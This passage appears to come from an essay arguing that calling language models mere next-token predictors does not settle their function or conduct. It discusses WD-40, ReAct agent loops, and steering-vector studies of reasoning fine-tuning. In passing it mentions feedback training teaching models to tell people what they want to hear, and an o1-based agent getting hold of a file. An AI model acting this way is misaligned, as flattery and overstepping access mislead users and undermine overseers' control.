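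Grzankowski and colleagues also misread the name "WD-40" as meaning that the company is now on its fortieth formula. The company told Snopes, for *What Does 'WD-40' Stand For?*, that the name comes from the lab book of the chemist Norm Larsen. In 1953 Larsen was trying to prevent corrosion by displacing water, and he succeeded on the fortieth attempt, so the other thirty-nine formulas came before the product. The correction helps their case, because nobody seems to have reworked the formula for lubrication. The company says the formula is more than 60 years old, although the mineral spirits in it are more refined than they once were.

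On a selected-effect theory, however, the important question is why the company still makes WD-40. An early customer, the aerospace company Convair, bought it in bulk to protect parts of Atlas missiles. According to the company, some Convair employees found uses for it at home, which suggested that other people might too, and it went on sale in San Diego shops in 1958. By 1960 a staff of seven was selling an average of 45 cases a day from the boots of their cars to hardware suppliers and sporting goods stores. Household and workshop uses clearly helped to keep it in production. If lubrication is a large part of what customers pay for, it helps to explain why new cans exist, and so it is a proper function on Millikan's theory. This doesn't require the formula to have changed, just as the Basset Hound's ears did not change.

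This does not make every use a function. The company has collected more than 2,000 uses from customers, and it reports that a bus driver in Asia used the spray to remove a python from the underside of a bus, but removing pythons is not why anyone makes WD-40. The company does watch what customers do with the product, though. WD-40 Company's *2025 Annual Report* describes finding new uses for its maintenance products as a form of innovation. Uses can therefore affect what the company sells, and to whom, even when the liquid stays the same.

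Grzankowski and colleagues could point out that the company recommends a separate line of bicycle products for long-term lubrication. When it wanted a better lubricant, it developed a different product and left the original alone. That supports their verdict if a new function requires redesign, but most theories of function do not require it. They could also have trouble applying the requirement consistently. They count moulds among the changes that made Play-Doh a toy, and the company put WD-40 into aerosol cans, which it describes as a turning point for the business. The can suits any use that involves spraying, so it is hardly a redesign for lubrication in particular, but it shows that changing a product can be hard to distinguish from changing how people use it.

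If they are wrong about WD-40, functions are easier to acquire than they suppose. Their conclusion about chat assistants would still hold, because post-training changes the model itself and so meets even their stricter requirement. The disagreement matters more for a model that a company sells without further training. On their account, new uses of that model would not become its functions, however popular they were, just as lubrication is not a function of WD-40. On a selected-effect theory, answering questions could become a function of the model if that was why the company kept it in service.

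### What "predicting the next token" describes

Murray Shanahan calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about language models, which is hard to dispute as a description of how they operate, even after post-training. But "prediction" describes the training better than the use, and Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) describes the two processes separately. Training compares the model's output with a correct next token, tens of trillions of times. When someone uses the model to write, there is no correct continuation to match. After reinforcement learning, a token may have a high probability because responses with that token in that place tended to earn a reward, even if it would not usually come next in existing text.

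How something works at each step doesn't determine what the whole process is for. A printer works by putting dots of ink on paper, but its function is to print documents.

Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument is about explanation. They imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone cannot explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but is not much help with whisking an egg. They compare explaining models only by prediction to the gene's-eye view in biology, on which genes are the only units of selection. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators get copied. A biologist who looked only at genes would miss how organisms are put together. Similarly,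 producing one token at a time explains how a model assembles a paragraph, but not why the paragraph is organised as it is.

This shows that "it predicts the next token" is a very incomplete explanation, but not that the system has another function. Someone who thinks the models only predict text can say that the baseball system differs because it learned from text about baseball. The argument from post-training has to show that the function changed.

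Scott Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten does not depend on post-training. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and according to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting what their senses will deliver next. Yet a person solving a sum is not thinking about reproduction or trying to forecast sensations, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for having children. Alexander calls next-token prediction an AI's job, not its species. A process that selects for one result can produce a mechanism that works in quite different terms and sometimes acts against that result.

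There is experimental evidence that next-token training can produce such mechanisms. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained probes, small separate programs, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal record of the board. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which showed that keeping track of the board had become part of how it predicted them.

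Goldstein and Levinstein argue that weights get their functions from how they help reduce the loss in training. If so, part of Othello-GPT has the function of tracking the board, even though the whole model was trained only to predict the next move. A system can therefore be a text predictor overall and contain parts that have other functions. This supports Alexander's claim that the objective does not determine what happens inside the model. Neither this argument nor the comparison with a monk shows that a language model has desires or makes plans.

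### Designers' intentions and training history

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, bases the function of ChatGPT on what its designers intended. Training uses human writing only as data about which words follow which. But the designers used that data to build something that gives true and relevant answers, so Wheeler argues that giving such answers is its proper function in Millikan's sense. Wheeler compares it to a thermostat that displays a temperature of 70.3 degrees. The thermostat intends nothing, but it displays a truth because its makers designed it to. On this account, an accidental duplicate of a language model, with no designers and no training on human writing, would not be stating truths.

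An appeal to design can therefore count against the argument from original design. If "built for" refers to design intent, and the designers of ChatGPT wanted something that answers questions, then they did not build it merely to predict text, because prediction was a means to that end. Wheeler's description of the function is probably too narrow, since people also ask ChatGPT for jokes and short stories, and its designers surely expected them to. An advantage of the description is that a false answer to a factual question is then a failure, which is how users regard it.

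Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, focuses on training rather than intentions. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has not spread and nobody has retrained the model. When asked for the capital, the model still outputs "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next token, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

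Williams chooses between these descriptions by adapting an idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A task is determined by the outcomes that stabilised the behaviour in the past, whether through natural selection, the survival of the individual or learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small, dark, flying things, but they have kept this habit because many of those things were nutritious. A frog that swallows a pellet fitting that description has therefore failed. Next-token training rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true, so for a base model "Warsaw" is a success. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the first. Williams concludes that if the raters are judging whether answers are honest and helpful, the meaning and truth of the responses help to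 cause the model's later behaviour, and the model can acquire the task of giving true answers.

This affects how researchers should score models' answers. Chen and colleagues altered two models' internal representations of where cities are, and found that the models became worse at naming the country a city is in. The experimenters scored the answers against real geography. Williams points out that neither model had been trained on human feedback, so the score should have measured how probable the answers were.

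Feedback training may not select for truth. The raters in the example might not have heard about Kraków either, in which case they would reward "Warsaw". Training directly stabilises getting a high score from a model that imitates people's preferences. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the second phase of training as essentially teaching a model to tell people what they want to hear. Williams can answer that raters often prefer an answer because it is true, just as frogs often catch flies when they snap at dark specks. That seems right for simple factual questions, which raters can check. When raters can't check an answer, it is more accurate to say that training selected for pleasing them. In either case, the model's task is no longer the one it had as a base model.

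A new task does not automatically make a system an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with correct answers, are not. Both kinds of system meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But Butlin argues that they differ because reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value. The resulting system exploits how its outputs affect its later inputs to do well over a whole episode. Supervised learning, in Butlin's words, produces systems that "merely learn to produce better outputs in response to individual inputs".

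Next-token training is on the supervised side of this distinction. The model predicts each token from the real text that came before it, so a bad guess never changes what it has to predict next. When developers instead reward whole responses, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the following ones. Training can then favour an early sentence because it makes a good ending more likely. By Butlin's criterion, reinforcement learning could therefore turn a text predictor into an agent, though its environment would be very limited if its outputs affected only the rest of its own response. The case for agency is stronger when training includes tools, because an output can then also change a file or web page that the model must deal with later.

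### Can an artifact have goals of its own?

A follower of Kant would say that none of this makes a language model an agent. Kant contrasted mechanisms such as watches, which get their purpose from their makers, with organisms, which grow, repair themselves and keep themselves alive, so that their survival is a goal of their own. On this view, acting requires goals of one's own. When developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, they replace one purpose imposed from outside with another. Further uses or training would do the same, so no change of function could turn an artifact into an agent.

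A Kantian can support this with a test. A human official who gives a wrong verdict may have done so by mistake or deliberately, whereas a machine that gives one has simply malfunctioned. The test is less decisive for a system that learns from rewards. If training happened to reward confident false answers, a model that gives one is working as its training shaped it to, though not as its developers wanted, so neither "malfunction" nor "deliberate lie" describes the answer very well.

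The Kantian argument applies equally to a chess program or a guided missile, so it does not depend on whether a system predicts text. A guided missile has no goals of its own in Kant's sense, but it still steers towards its target and corrects its course if the target moves. The argument may show that responsibility for what a machine does always lies with people, but it does not rule out a machine choosing actions to reach a goal that somebody else gave it, which is all that engineers usually mean by "agent".

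### Why function does not settle conduct

WD-40 will loosen a stiff hinge whether its function is to lubricate, to displace water or both. The argument from original design overlooks this when it moves from step 3, that the model is a text predictor and not an agent, to step 4, that warnings about agents do not apply to it. Even if step 3 is true, step 4 requires a further premise:

*A system whose function is to predict text will not do what the warnings describe, whatever software people connect it to.*

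Few philosophers of function could accept this premise. Selected-effect theorists distinguish a thing's function from its other effects, such as the noise of a laptop fan. Function essentialists hold that a chair's function makes it a chair, but they accept that a thrown chair can break a window. Causal-role theorists tie function more closely to what a thing does, since they define a part's function as something it contributes to a larger system. But the model in a coding agent contributes the choice of commands, so choosing commands would be one of its functions there. Causal-role theorists could therefore accept the premise only by giving up the claim that such a model is only a text predictor.

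Grzankowski and colleagues seem to accept something like the premise when they doubt that mere next-token predictors could pose an existential threat. But they also believe that WD-40 lubricates very well without being a lubricant, so they should allow that a system could be dangerous as an agent without having the function of one. The same gap between a system's function and what it can do appears in Newport's discussion of OpenAI's o1 model, where an agent built around a mere "word guesser" still got hold of the file.

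A weaker and more plausible premise is that a system built for one job will probably be bad at others. Engineers have good reason to believe this about most tools, but it is less convincing for text prediction, because people write about nearly everything they do. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a medical case history in which a bat farmer arrives with a cough and then develops another symptom. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to keep improving, a model eventually needs something like a theory of the disease. It has to work out in advance what the doctor only had to record. Being good at prediction therefore sets no clear limit on what else a system can do. *Against LLM Reductionism* notes that even someone who grants that models are pattern matchers might ask why that matters.

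Even a very capable model might have no lasting tendency to pursue anything, and some of the warnings are about machines with aims of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether a model represents the world and whether its outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that it is pursuing goals. In 2024 they found suggestive evidence of goals in how models behaved in games, but considered it inconclusive. The Kantian argument gives a reason to accept the missing premise for warnings about machines that set their own goals, but not for warnings about a machine that does harm while pursuing a goal that a user typed in.

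Having a function doesn't guarantee that a system will perform it, either. If post-training gives a chat assistant the function of answering truthfully, it can still give false answers, just as a defective can opener can fail to open cans. Its function does affect what people may reasonably expect of it. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, people hold an adviser to a different standard from a device that only continues text. But whether a particular assistant meets that standard, or does something dangerous when a scaffold lets it run commands, depends on how that model behaves with those tools.

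## A text predictor placed in an action loop without retraining

In 2022, researchers connected language models to programs that carried out what the models wrote, without changing the models' weights. We can see the effect of a change in use more clearly here than by comparing a chat assistant with its base model, because those two differ in both weights and use.

### Plans without feedback

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used VirtualHome, a simulated home, to test whether a language model could direct a household robot without further training. Their prompt contained one task with its list of steps, followed by the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and the model continued with steps for the new task. Human judges, asked whether the steps would complete the task, approved GPT-3's plans 78% of the time and plans written by people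 70% of the time. The comparison slightly favours GPT-3, because the people had to build their plans from a fixed set of actions and GPT-3 did not.

Only 8% of GPT-3's plans would run. The simulator did not recognise "open TV" as an instruction to switch it on, and it rejected any plan that took milk from a fridge without opening the door. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second language model, which compared each step GPT-3 wrote with the 47,522 steps the simulator allowed and picked a close match. They put the matching step into the prompt so that GPT-3 continued from something the robot could do. They also chose a more relevant example for each task. After this, 73% of the plans would run, but the judges' approval fell to 66%.

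GPT-3 was planning here, but it was not yet part of an agent, because it received no information about what happened in the house. Huang and colleagues compare it to a person who writes a plan from imagination. If a cup was not where the plan assumed, the remaining steps stayed the same.

### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, fed the results back to the model. Their method, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", mostly used PaLM-540B, a Google base model with 540 billion weights. One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the player types commands such as "go to fridge 1". The method works as follows:

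1. A person writes a prompt containing two complete games, with the player's commands, the game's replies and an occasional thought about what to do next. The opening of a new game and its goal come after them.
2. The model continues the text with either a thought or a command.
3. The program passes any command to the game. A thought stays in the text but changes nothing in the game.
4. The program pastes the game's reply, called the observation, at the end of the text.
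5. The model predicts what comes next in the longer text, and the cycle repeats.

The program has to stop the model at the end of each command. Otherwise a text predictor would also invent the game's reply, since the examples in the prompt contain both commands and replies. The result would be a story about somebody cleaning a knife. In the loop, the model instead receives the game's real reply and has to continue from that.

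The table condenses one of the games Yao and colleagues published, in which the goal was to put a clean knife on a countertop.

| The model writes | The program adds |
|---|---|
| Thought: find a knife, clean it in the sink, put it on a countertop | OK |
| Thought: a knife could be in a cabinet, in a drawer or on a countertop, so start with cabinet 1 | OK |
| Go to cabinet 1 | There is a bowl here |
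| Go to countertop 2 (after trying nine more places) | There is a knife here, among other things |
| Thought: the knife is found, so take it | OK |
| Take the knife | The knife is in hand |
| Thought: go to the sink and clean it | OK |
| Go to the sink | There are a fork, a lettuce and a spatula here |
| Clean the knife | The knife is clean |
| Go to countertop 1 and put the knife down | The knife is on the countertop |

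Six of the places the model tried were closed cabinets and drawers, and it moved on without opening any of them. Luckily, there was a knife in plain view.

A little notation shows why the model needed no retraining. At step *t*, an agent has a context made up of everything it has observed and done so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t)$$

Here each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The agent chooses its next action with a policy, π(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context. A base model already gives the probability of any continuation of a text, so it can serve as the policy if the context is a text and the actions are phrases. ReAct also enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. Anything the model writes in L is a thought, which affects the game only by entering the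 context for later predictions.

### How well it worked

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 134 ALFWorld games that were not among the examples. They also tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. There the system had to find and buy an item that matched a customer's instructions, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The table gives success rates. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several prompts or trials.

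| System | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B with thoughts and actions | 71% | 40.0% |
| PaLM-540B with actions only | 45% | 30.1% |
| System trained to imitate experts | 37% | 29.1% |
| Imitation followed by reinforcement learning | not tested | 28.7% |
| Human experts | not tested | 59.6% |

The imitation system for ALFWorld had learned from 100,000 expert games for each type of task, while PaLM had two examples in its prompt. These results are now mainly of historical interest because current agents do far harder work, but they still show that a model with no training for action could outperform systems trained for the job.

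Without written thoughts, PaLM often lost track of what it was doing. In the knife game, it picked up the knife, then tried to clean it without going to the sink. The game returned a message that nothing had happened. PaLM then went round the countertops, tried again from the wrong place, and repeated the same cycle of commands until the game ended.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that reasoning explains the results. It attributes success in games like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples and the new task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt performance. This explanation is plausible, because Yao and colleagues did give the model examples of the same type of task it faced. It accounts less well for the gap between 71% and 45%, since the prompts without thoughts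 came from the same example games. The criticism is about how far the ability extends, and even a system that can only handle familiar kinds of task still has to find the knife in a kitchen it has not seen before.

### Why a text predictor can do this

A base model can pursue a goal even though its next-token loss has no term for goals. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) explains this by the source of the training text. People write to achieve things, and what they write depends on what they believe and want. To predict a passage well, a model therefore has to infer something about the writer's beliefs and goals.

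Andreas illustrates the argument with an imaginary encyclopedia, each of whose articles has a single author. Some authors believe one set of statements, A, and others believe a different set, B. A third group believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. The best possible prediction of the next statement, *x*, given the article so far, *c*, is a weighted average over the types of author, *k*:

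$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{k} p(x \mid c, k)\; p(k \mid c)$$

The last term is the probability that an author of type *k* wrote the article, given the text so far. A predictor that cannot estimate it will mix up the authors' beliefs and predict the text less accurately.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles by different types of author, without labels for who wrote which. By the fifth token of a new article, a probe could recover the type of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. Andreas then set the network's starting state to its average for articles by A-type authors, and it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent authors, and this representation controlled what it wrote.

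Larger models trained on real text show traces of the same thing. Andreas describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on models that continued laboratory instructions. When the researchers changed a model's internal record of a beaker from full to empty, its continuations never included pouring the beaker out. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues asked models questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions. Andreas's interpretation is that each prompt indicated what kind of author the model should simulate.

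The same account fits ReAct. After two games played by a sensible person, the third is likely to be played by one too. When the game prints that the fridge is closed, that player's next line is probably a command to open it, so the most likely continuation is also a useful action. The account may also explain why the system gets stuck, since a text that already contains the same failed command three times looks like the record of a player who will try it a fourth time. Yao and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, that their program always chose the most probable next token. The two explanations are compatible.

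Andreas does not conclude that a language model is an agent. The encyclopedia network does not describe its small world consistently, since it will write one article as an A-type author and the next as a B-type author, but it can "be straightforwardly made to act like" one of them. Andreas also thought that the models of 2022 lacked much of what a robust agent needs, including long-term memory and a way to solve planning problems. A scaffold can supply some of this by storing text outside the model.

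### What the builders wanted

OpenAI's papers describe a broader aim for GPT-2 and GPT-3 than continuing documents, which makes using them to direct a robot a less surprising new use. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, describes the goal of moving from "narrow experts" to general systems that could perform many tasks without a hand-labelled dataset for each. Next-word prediction was a way to build such systems. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform these tasks "in order to better predict them".

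OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a model "trained simply to predict the next word" and also lists writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition among the likely applications. Someone who quotes only the first statement describes the training objective correctly but omits the design intent.

GPT-3 continued the same plan on a larger scale. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted language systems that could switch between tasks as fluidly as people do, given an instruction or a few examples. In discussing limitations, they suggested that a virtual assistant, for instance, may be easier to understand as acting towards goals than as only predicting. They expected pure prediction to run into limits, and proposed reinforcement learning and objectives learned from people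 as possible remedies.

Acting towards a goal was far from these models' training objective but much closer to the design intent. It was not exactly what the builders had in mind, since nearly all the tasks they tested began and ended with text, and intending a model for "many tasks" is not the same as intending it for household robotics. Brown and colleagues also warned that malicious users might repurpose language models in very different environments from the ones researchers intended. Their paper therefore gives little support to anyone who infers a model's future uses from its original purpose.

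### Base models that learn from agents

PaLM in 2022 was close to a pure case of a text predictor used for something else. More recent base models may not be, because developers have begun to prepare them for agent work before post-training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) extends the pre-training of an existing base model to teach it agent behaviour. After the same post-training, the extended model outperformed an ordinary base model in every configuration. Results also varied greatly with the post-training data, so the early preparation does not replace post-training. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes agentic pre-training for a small model with 2 billion weights. Its base version came close to a base model twice its size on tests of planning, error handling and tool use.

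Developers can prepare a model to act without changing the next-token loss. They can instead change the training text, for instance by adding records in which an agent pursues a goal, calls a tool and responds to the result. The model still learns only to predict the next token, but the developers chose that text to make it good at acting. The statement "It was only trained to predict text" would be true of such a model, but a reader could infer almost nothing from it about what the developers built the model to do.

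*APTBench* (2025) states that running base models through realistic agent tasks from start to finish is not feasible, because they struggle with complex instructions and long exchanges. It tests them instead on fixed questions about planning and action. ReAct had already run a base model through whole tasks three years earlier, but in a much simpler environment. A year after *APTBench*, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) introduced ASAP, which adapts existing scaffolds so that base models can carry out full agent tasks by completing text, with no change to their weights. ASAP can distinguish between different base models and between successive stages of one training run. The ability to act in a loop therefore develops at least partly during pre-training, and researchers can track its development. However, they would need to know what was in a recent model's training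 text before they could call that ability a by-product of ordinary prediction.

### Is the agent the model or the whole system?

A base model on its own does not meet the usual engineering definition of an agent, because it neither carries out actions nor receives their results. The scaffold can do both but cannot choose sensible commands. Only the two together meet the definition, so the agent is the model with its scaffold.

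The text that passes between the model and the program also matters. In one ALFWorld game, the system failed after the model wrote a false thought. Yao and colleagues deleted the false sentence and added some hints to a later thought, without changing the model or the program, and the system then completed the task. The plan was in the written record, and changing the record changed what the system did. The choice of examples in the prompt mattered too. With the same model and games, the success rate ranged from 48% with the worst prompt to 71% with the best.

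A better model still makes a better agent. When Yao and colleagues replaced PaLM with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, success on ALFWorld rose from 71% to 78% with the same prompts. Anyone who wants to know how an agent will behave therefore has to study the model, but tests of the model alone can miss what it will do when its output triggers actions.

The philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros deny that even whole systems built on language models are autonomous agents. The ALFWorld system fits their view, because the game supplied its goal and the system had no stake in whether the knife got clean. This is a fair objection to calling the system autonomous in a demanding sense, but like the Kantian argument, it does not rule out an agent that pursues a goal somebody gave it.

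Perrier and Bennett (2025) object that agents of this kind inherit the faults of the language models inside them. Results from ReAct support this objection. When Yao and colleagues used the method to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, 47% of the failures they examined came from faulty reasoning, which included repeating earlier thoughts and actions. It is a mistake to treat such a system as a dependable agent with stable aims. The system can still do harm, however, because an invented fact that would only be a false sentence in an essay can become a command in an action loop. Yao and colleagues recognized this danger and restricted their experiments to Wikipedia and a simulated shop where the model could not make real purchases.

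### Which theories grant a new function

Yao and colleagues used PaLM to play ALFWorld without changing its weights. Whether PaLM gained a function depends on whether use alone is enough to give it one.

On the causal-role theory, placing the model in the loop is enough to give it the function of choosing commands from the first move, because that is what it contributes to the system that plays the game. Preston would call this a system function and Artiga a marginal one. An intentionalist who counts users' intentions would also grant the model this function, since the experimenters meant it to choose actions. ICE theory fits the case unusually well, because Yao and colleagues believed that the model could do the job, had experiments to justify the belief and published their prompts so that others could follow the same plan.

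Under selected-effect theories, the model does not gain a new proper function on first use, because its success in the game played no part in why it existed. It would gain one if a company kept it in service because customers ran agents on it, though Grzankowski and colleagues would still require someone to redesign it for that role. Yao and colleagues moved toward such a redesign by fine-tuning smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 records of successful attempts. When only prompted to reason and act, these models did poorly at question answering. After fine-tuning, reasoning and acting became the best of the four methods compared. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the prompted model would be an exaptation and the fine-tuning a secondary adaptation.

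On Goldstein and Levinstein's view, weights get their functions from how they helped to reduce the loss in training. If Andreas is right, some of PaLM's weights may already have had the function of working out what a person with a certain goal would do next before anyone connected the model to a game. The loop would then use that function in a new way, by carrying out the predicted action instead of only printing it.

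The theories disagree much less about the whole system. Its makers are Yao and colleagues, rather than the people who trained PaLM, and they designed the prompt and the loop for acting. Even an intentionalist who counts only makers' intentions therefore has to accept that the system is for acting. Gould and Vrba's black heron is similar, because a new behaviour puts an unchanged wing to use. The argument from original design starts from the premise that the makers built the model to predict text, which may be true of the model but is false of the agent that contains it.

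## Reasoning training that reuses a base model's internal signal

Yao and colleagues put PaLM in a loop without changing its weights, so only its surroundings could give it a new role. Further training does change the weights, and researchers can then examine the model's internals to find out whether training built new parts or reused old ones. In one case, they found an old signal that seems to have acquired a new function.

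Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Partway through a solution, such a model often backtracks, writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. In this case, DeepSeek trained Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on text from its own reasoning model, R1. Ward and colleagues never saw the base model backtrack, so they could ask what distillation had added.

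### Activations and steering vectors

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each layer outputs several thousand numbers for that token, called activations, which change with the text, unlike the model's weights. These numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some of the things a model represents seem to correspond to directions in that space. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model generates text, to see how its output changes.

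Ward and colleagues found their vectors by a method called difference of means:

1. The reasoning model wrote answers to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
2. The researchers ran both models over this same text and recorded the activations at tokens shortly before each of those sentences.
3. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average for the text in general.

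In symbols, the steering vector **v** is

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{A}(D_+) - \bar{A}(D), \qquad \bar{A}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{s \in S_i} A(p_i)[s]$$

Here *D* is the whole collection of texts, *D*<sub>+</sub> is the part that leads to backtracking, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the set of chosen positions in text *p<sub>i</sub>*, and *A*(*p<sub>i</sub>*)[*s*] is the list of activations at position *s*. The subtraction removes what the activations have in common, such as signs that the text is about geometry, and leaves what distinguishes the moments before the model backtracks.

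The researchers then added a multiple of each vector to each model's activations as it generated text, and counted how many times it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The vector from the base model worked about as well on the reasoning model as the reasoning model's own vector. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the vectors probably capture much the same thing.

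Steering worked best around layer 10, with vectors taken from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking. Those tokens usually fall at the start of the previous sentence, so the signal is present well before the word "Wait". The vector also does more than push the model towards that word. Ward and colleagues calculated that the layer 10 vector would not directly raise the scores of "wait" and "but" by a significant amount. Vectors from later layers did raise those scores, but were worse at causing backtracking.

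Other changes to the activations had weaker effects, although random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often. This may be because part of the mechanism responds to anything that seems to have gone wrong, but Ward and colleagues left the effect for later research. They also don't know what the signal represents in the base model, and suggest that it may be something more abstract than backtracking. One possibility is that it indicates that an argument isn't working. A text predictor could use this information, because writers often change direction when that happens.

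The signal cannot be the whole mechanism, because it appears in many passages where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers, unlike refusal, which earlier research traced to a single direction in chat models. Their word count is also a rough measure. When they checked the sentences it picked out, about 83% were real backtracking. They studied only one pair of models and describe the result as an existence proof.

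### What distillation adds

Distillation may differ from reinforcement learning in how much of the base model it reuses. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models, including the pair that Ward and colleagues had used. For each base model, they trained separate steering vectors for several kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The base model then wrote the answer, while the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply and when. If the base model can already carry out the steps and lacks only the ability to tell when to use them, this hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model.

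The hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy on mathematics problems for four models trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, about 11% for four distilled models, and almost none for the Llama pair. On one set of 500 problems, steering raised the base model's score from 32.3% to 33.1%, while the distilled model scored 94.0%.

This fits the backtracking experiment better than it first seems. The base model already had the signal, but adding more of it did nothing, presumably because nothing later in the network responded to it by backtracking. Distillation seems to have built or reshaped whatever does respond. The Llama pair is therefore good evidence that training can reuse an existing part of the base model, but it is poor evidence that the base model could already reason and needed only a prompt. Venhoff and colleagues concede that their vectors may have missed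 some of what the distilled models learned.

### A reorganised chain of reasoning

A signal at one layer shows little about how a model works through a solution from start to finish. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, 2026) studied the whole sequence in four pairs of models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, again including the Llama pair. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and fitted a statistical model that treats the solution as moving among a small number of hidden states. Each state has its own rule for how the activations change, and a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other.

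In all four pairs, the reasoning model's moves between states were further from random than the base model's. On a measure where 0 means that every state is equally likely to come next, the Llama pair's score rose from 0.48 in the base model to 0.60 in the reasoning model, and the smallest pair's rose from 0.39 to 0.61. The difference remained when the researchers looked only at problems both models had solved, so getting more answers right doesn't fully explain it. When they nudged base models towards the reasoning models' pattern of moves, the base models solved some hard problems they had consistently failed.

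Harrasse and colleagues describe the change as a global reorganisation. This is compatible with the reuse of an old signal, because a model can reuse a part while changing the order and circumstances of its use. The Llama pair had about the same effective number of states before and after training, 4.60 and 4.65, but the reasoning model stayed in the same state from one sentence to the next 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the base model. The researchers fitted the states to each model separately, so they may not be the same states.

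It is less clear how much of this organisation existed beforehand. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of R1's reasoning texts, the number of states it used on one set of problems rose from about two to nine in the first quarter of training. They conclude that the structure was not already there. Elsewhere they argue that reinforcement learning amplifies existing structure instead of creating it, but that argument is theoretical. Three of their four reasoning models were trained by distillation and the fourth by a mixture of methods, so their comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

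### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that were beyond the base model. Many of them use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

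A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

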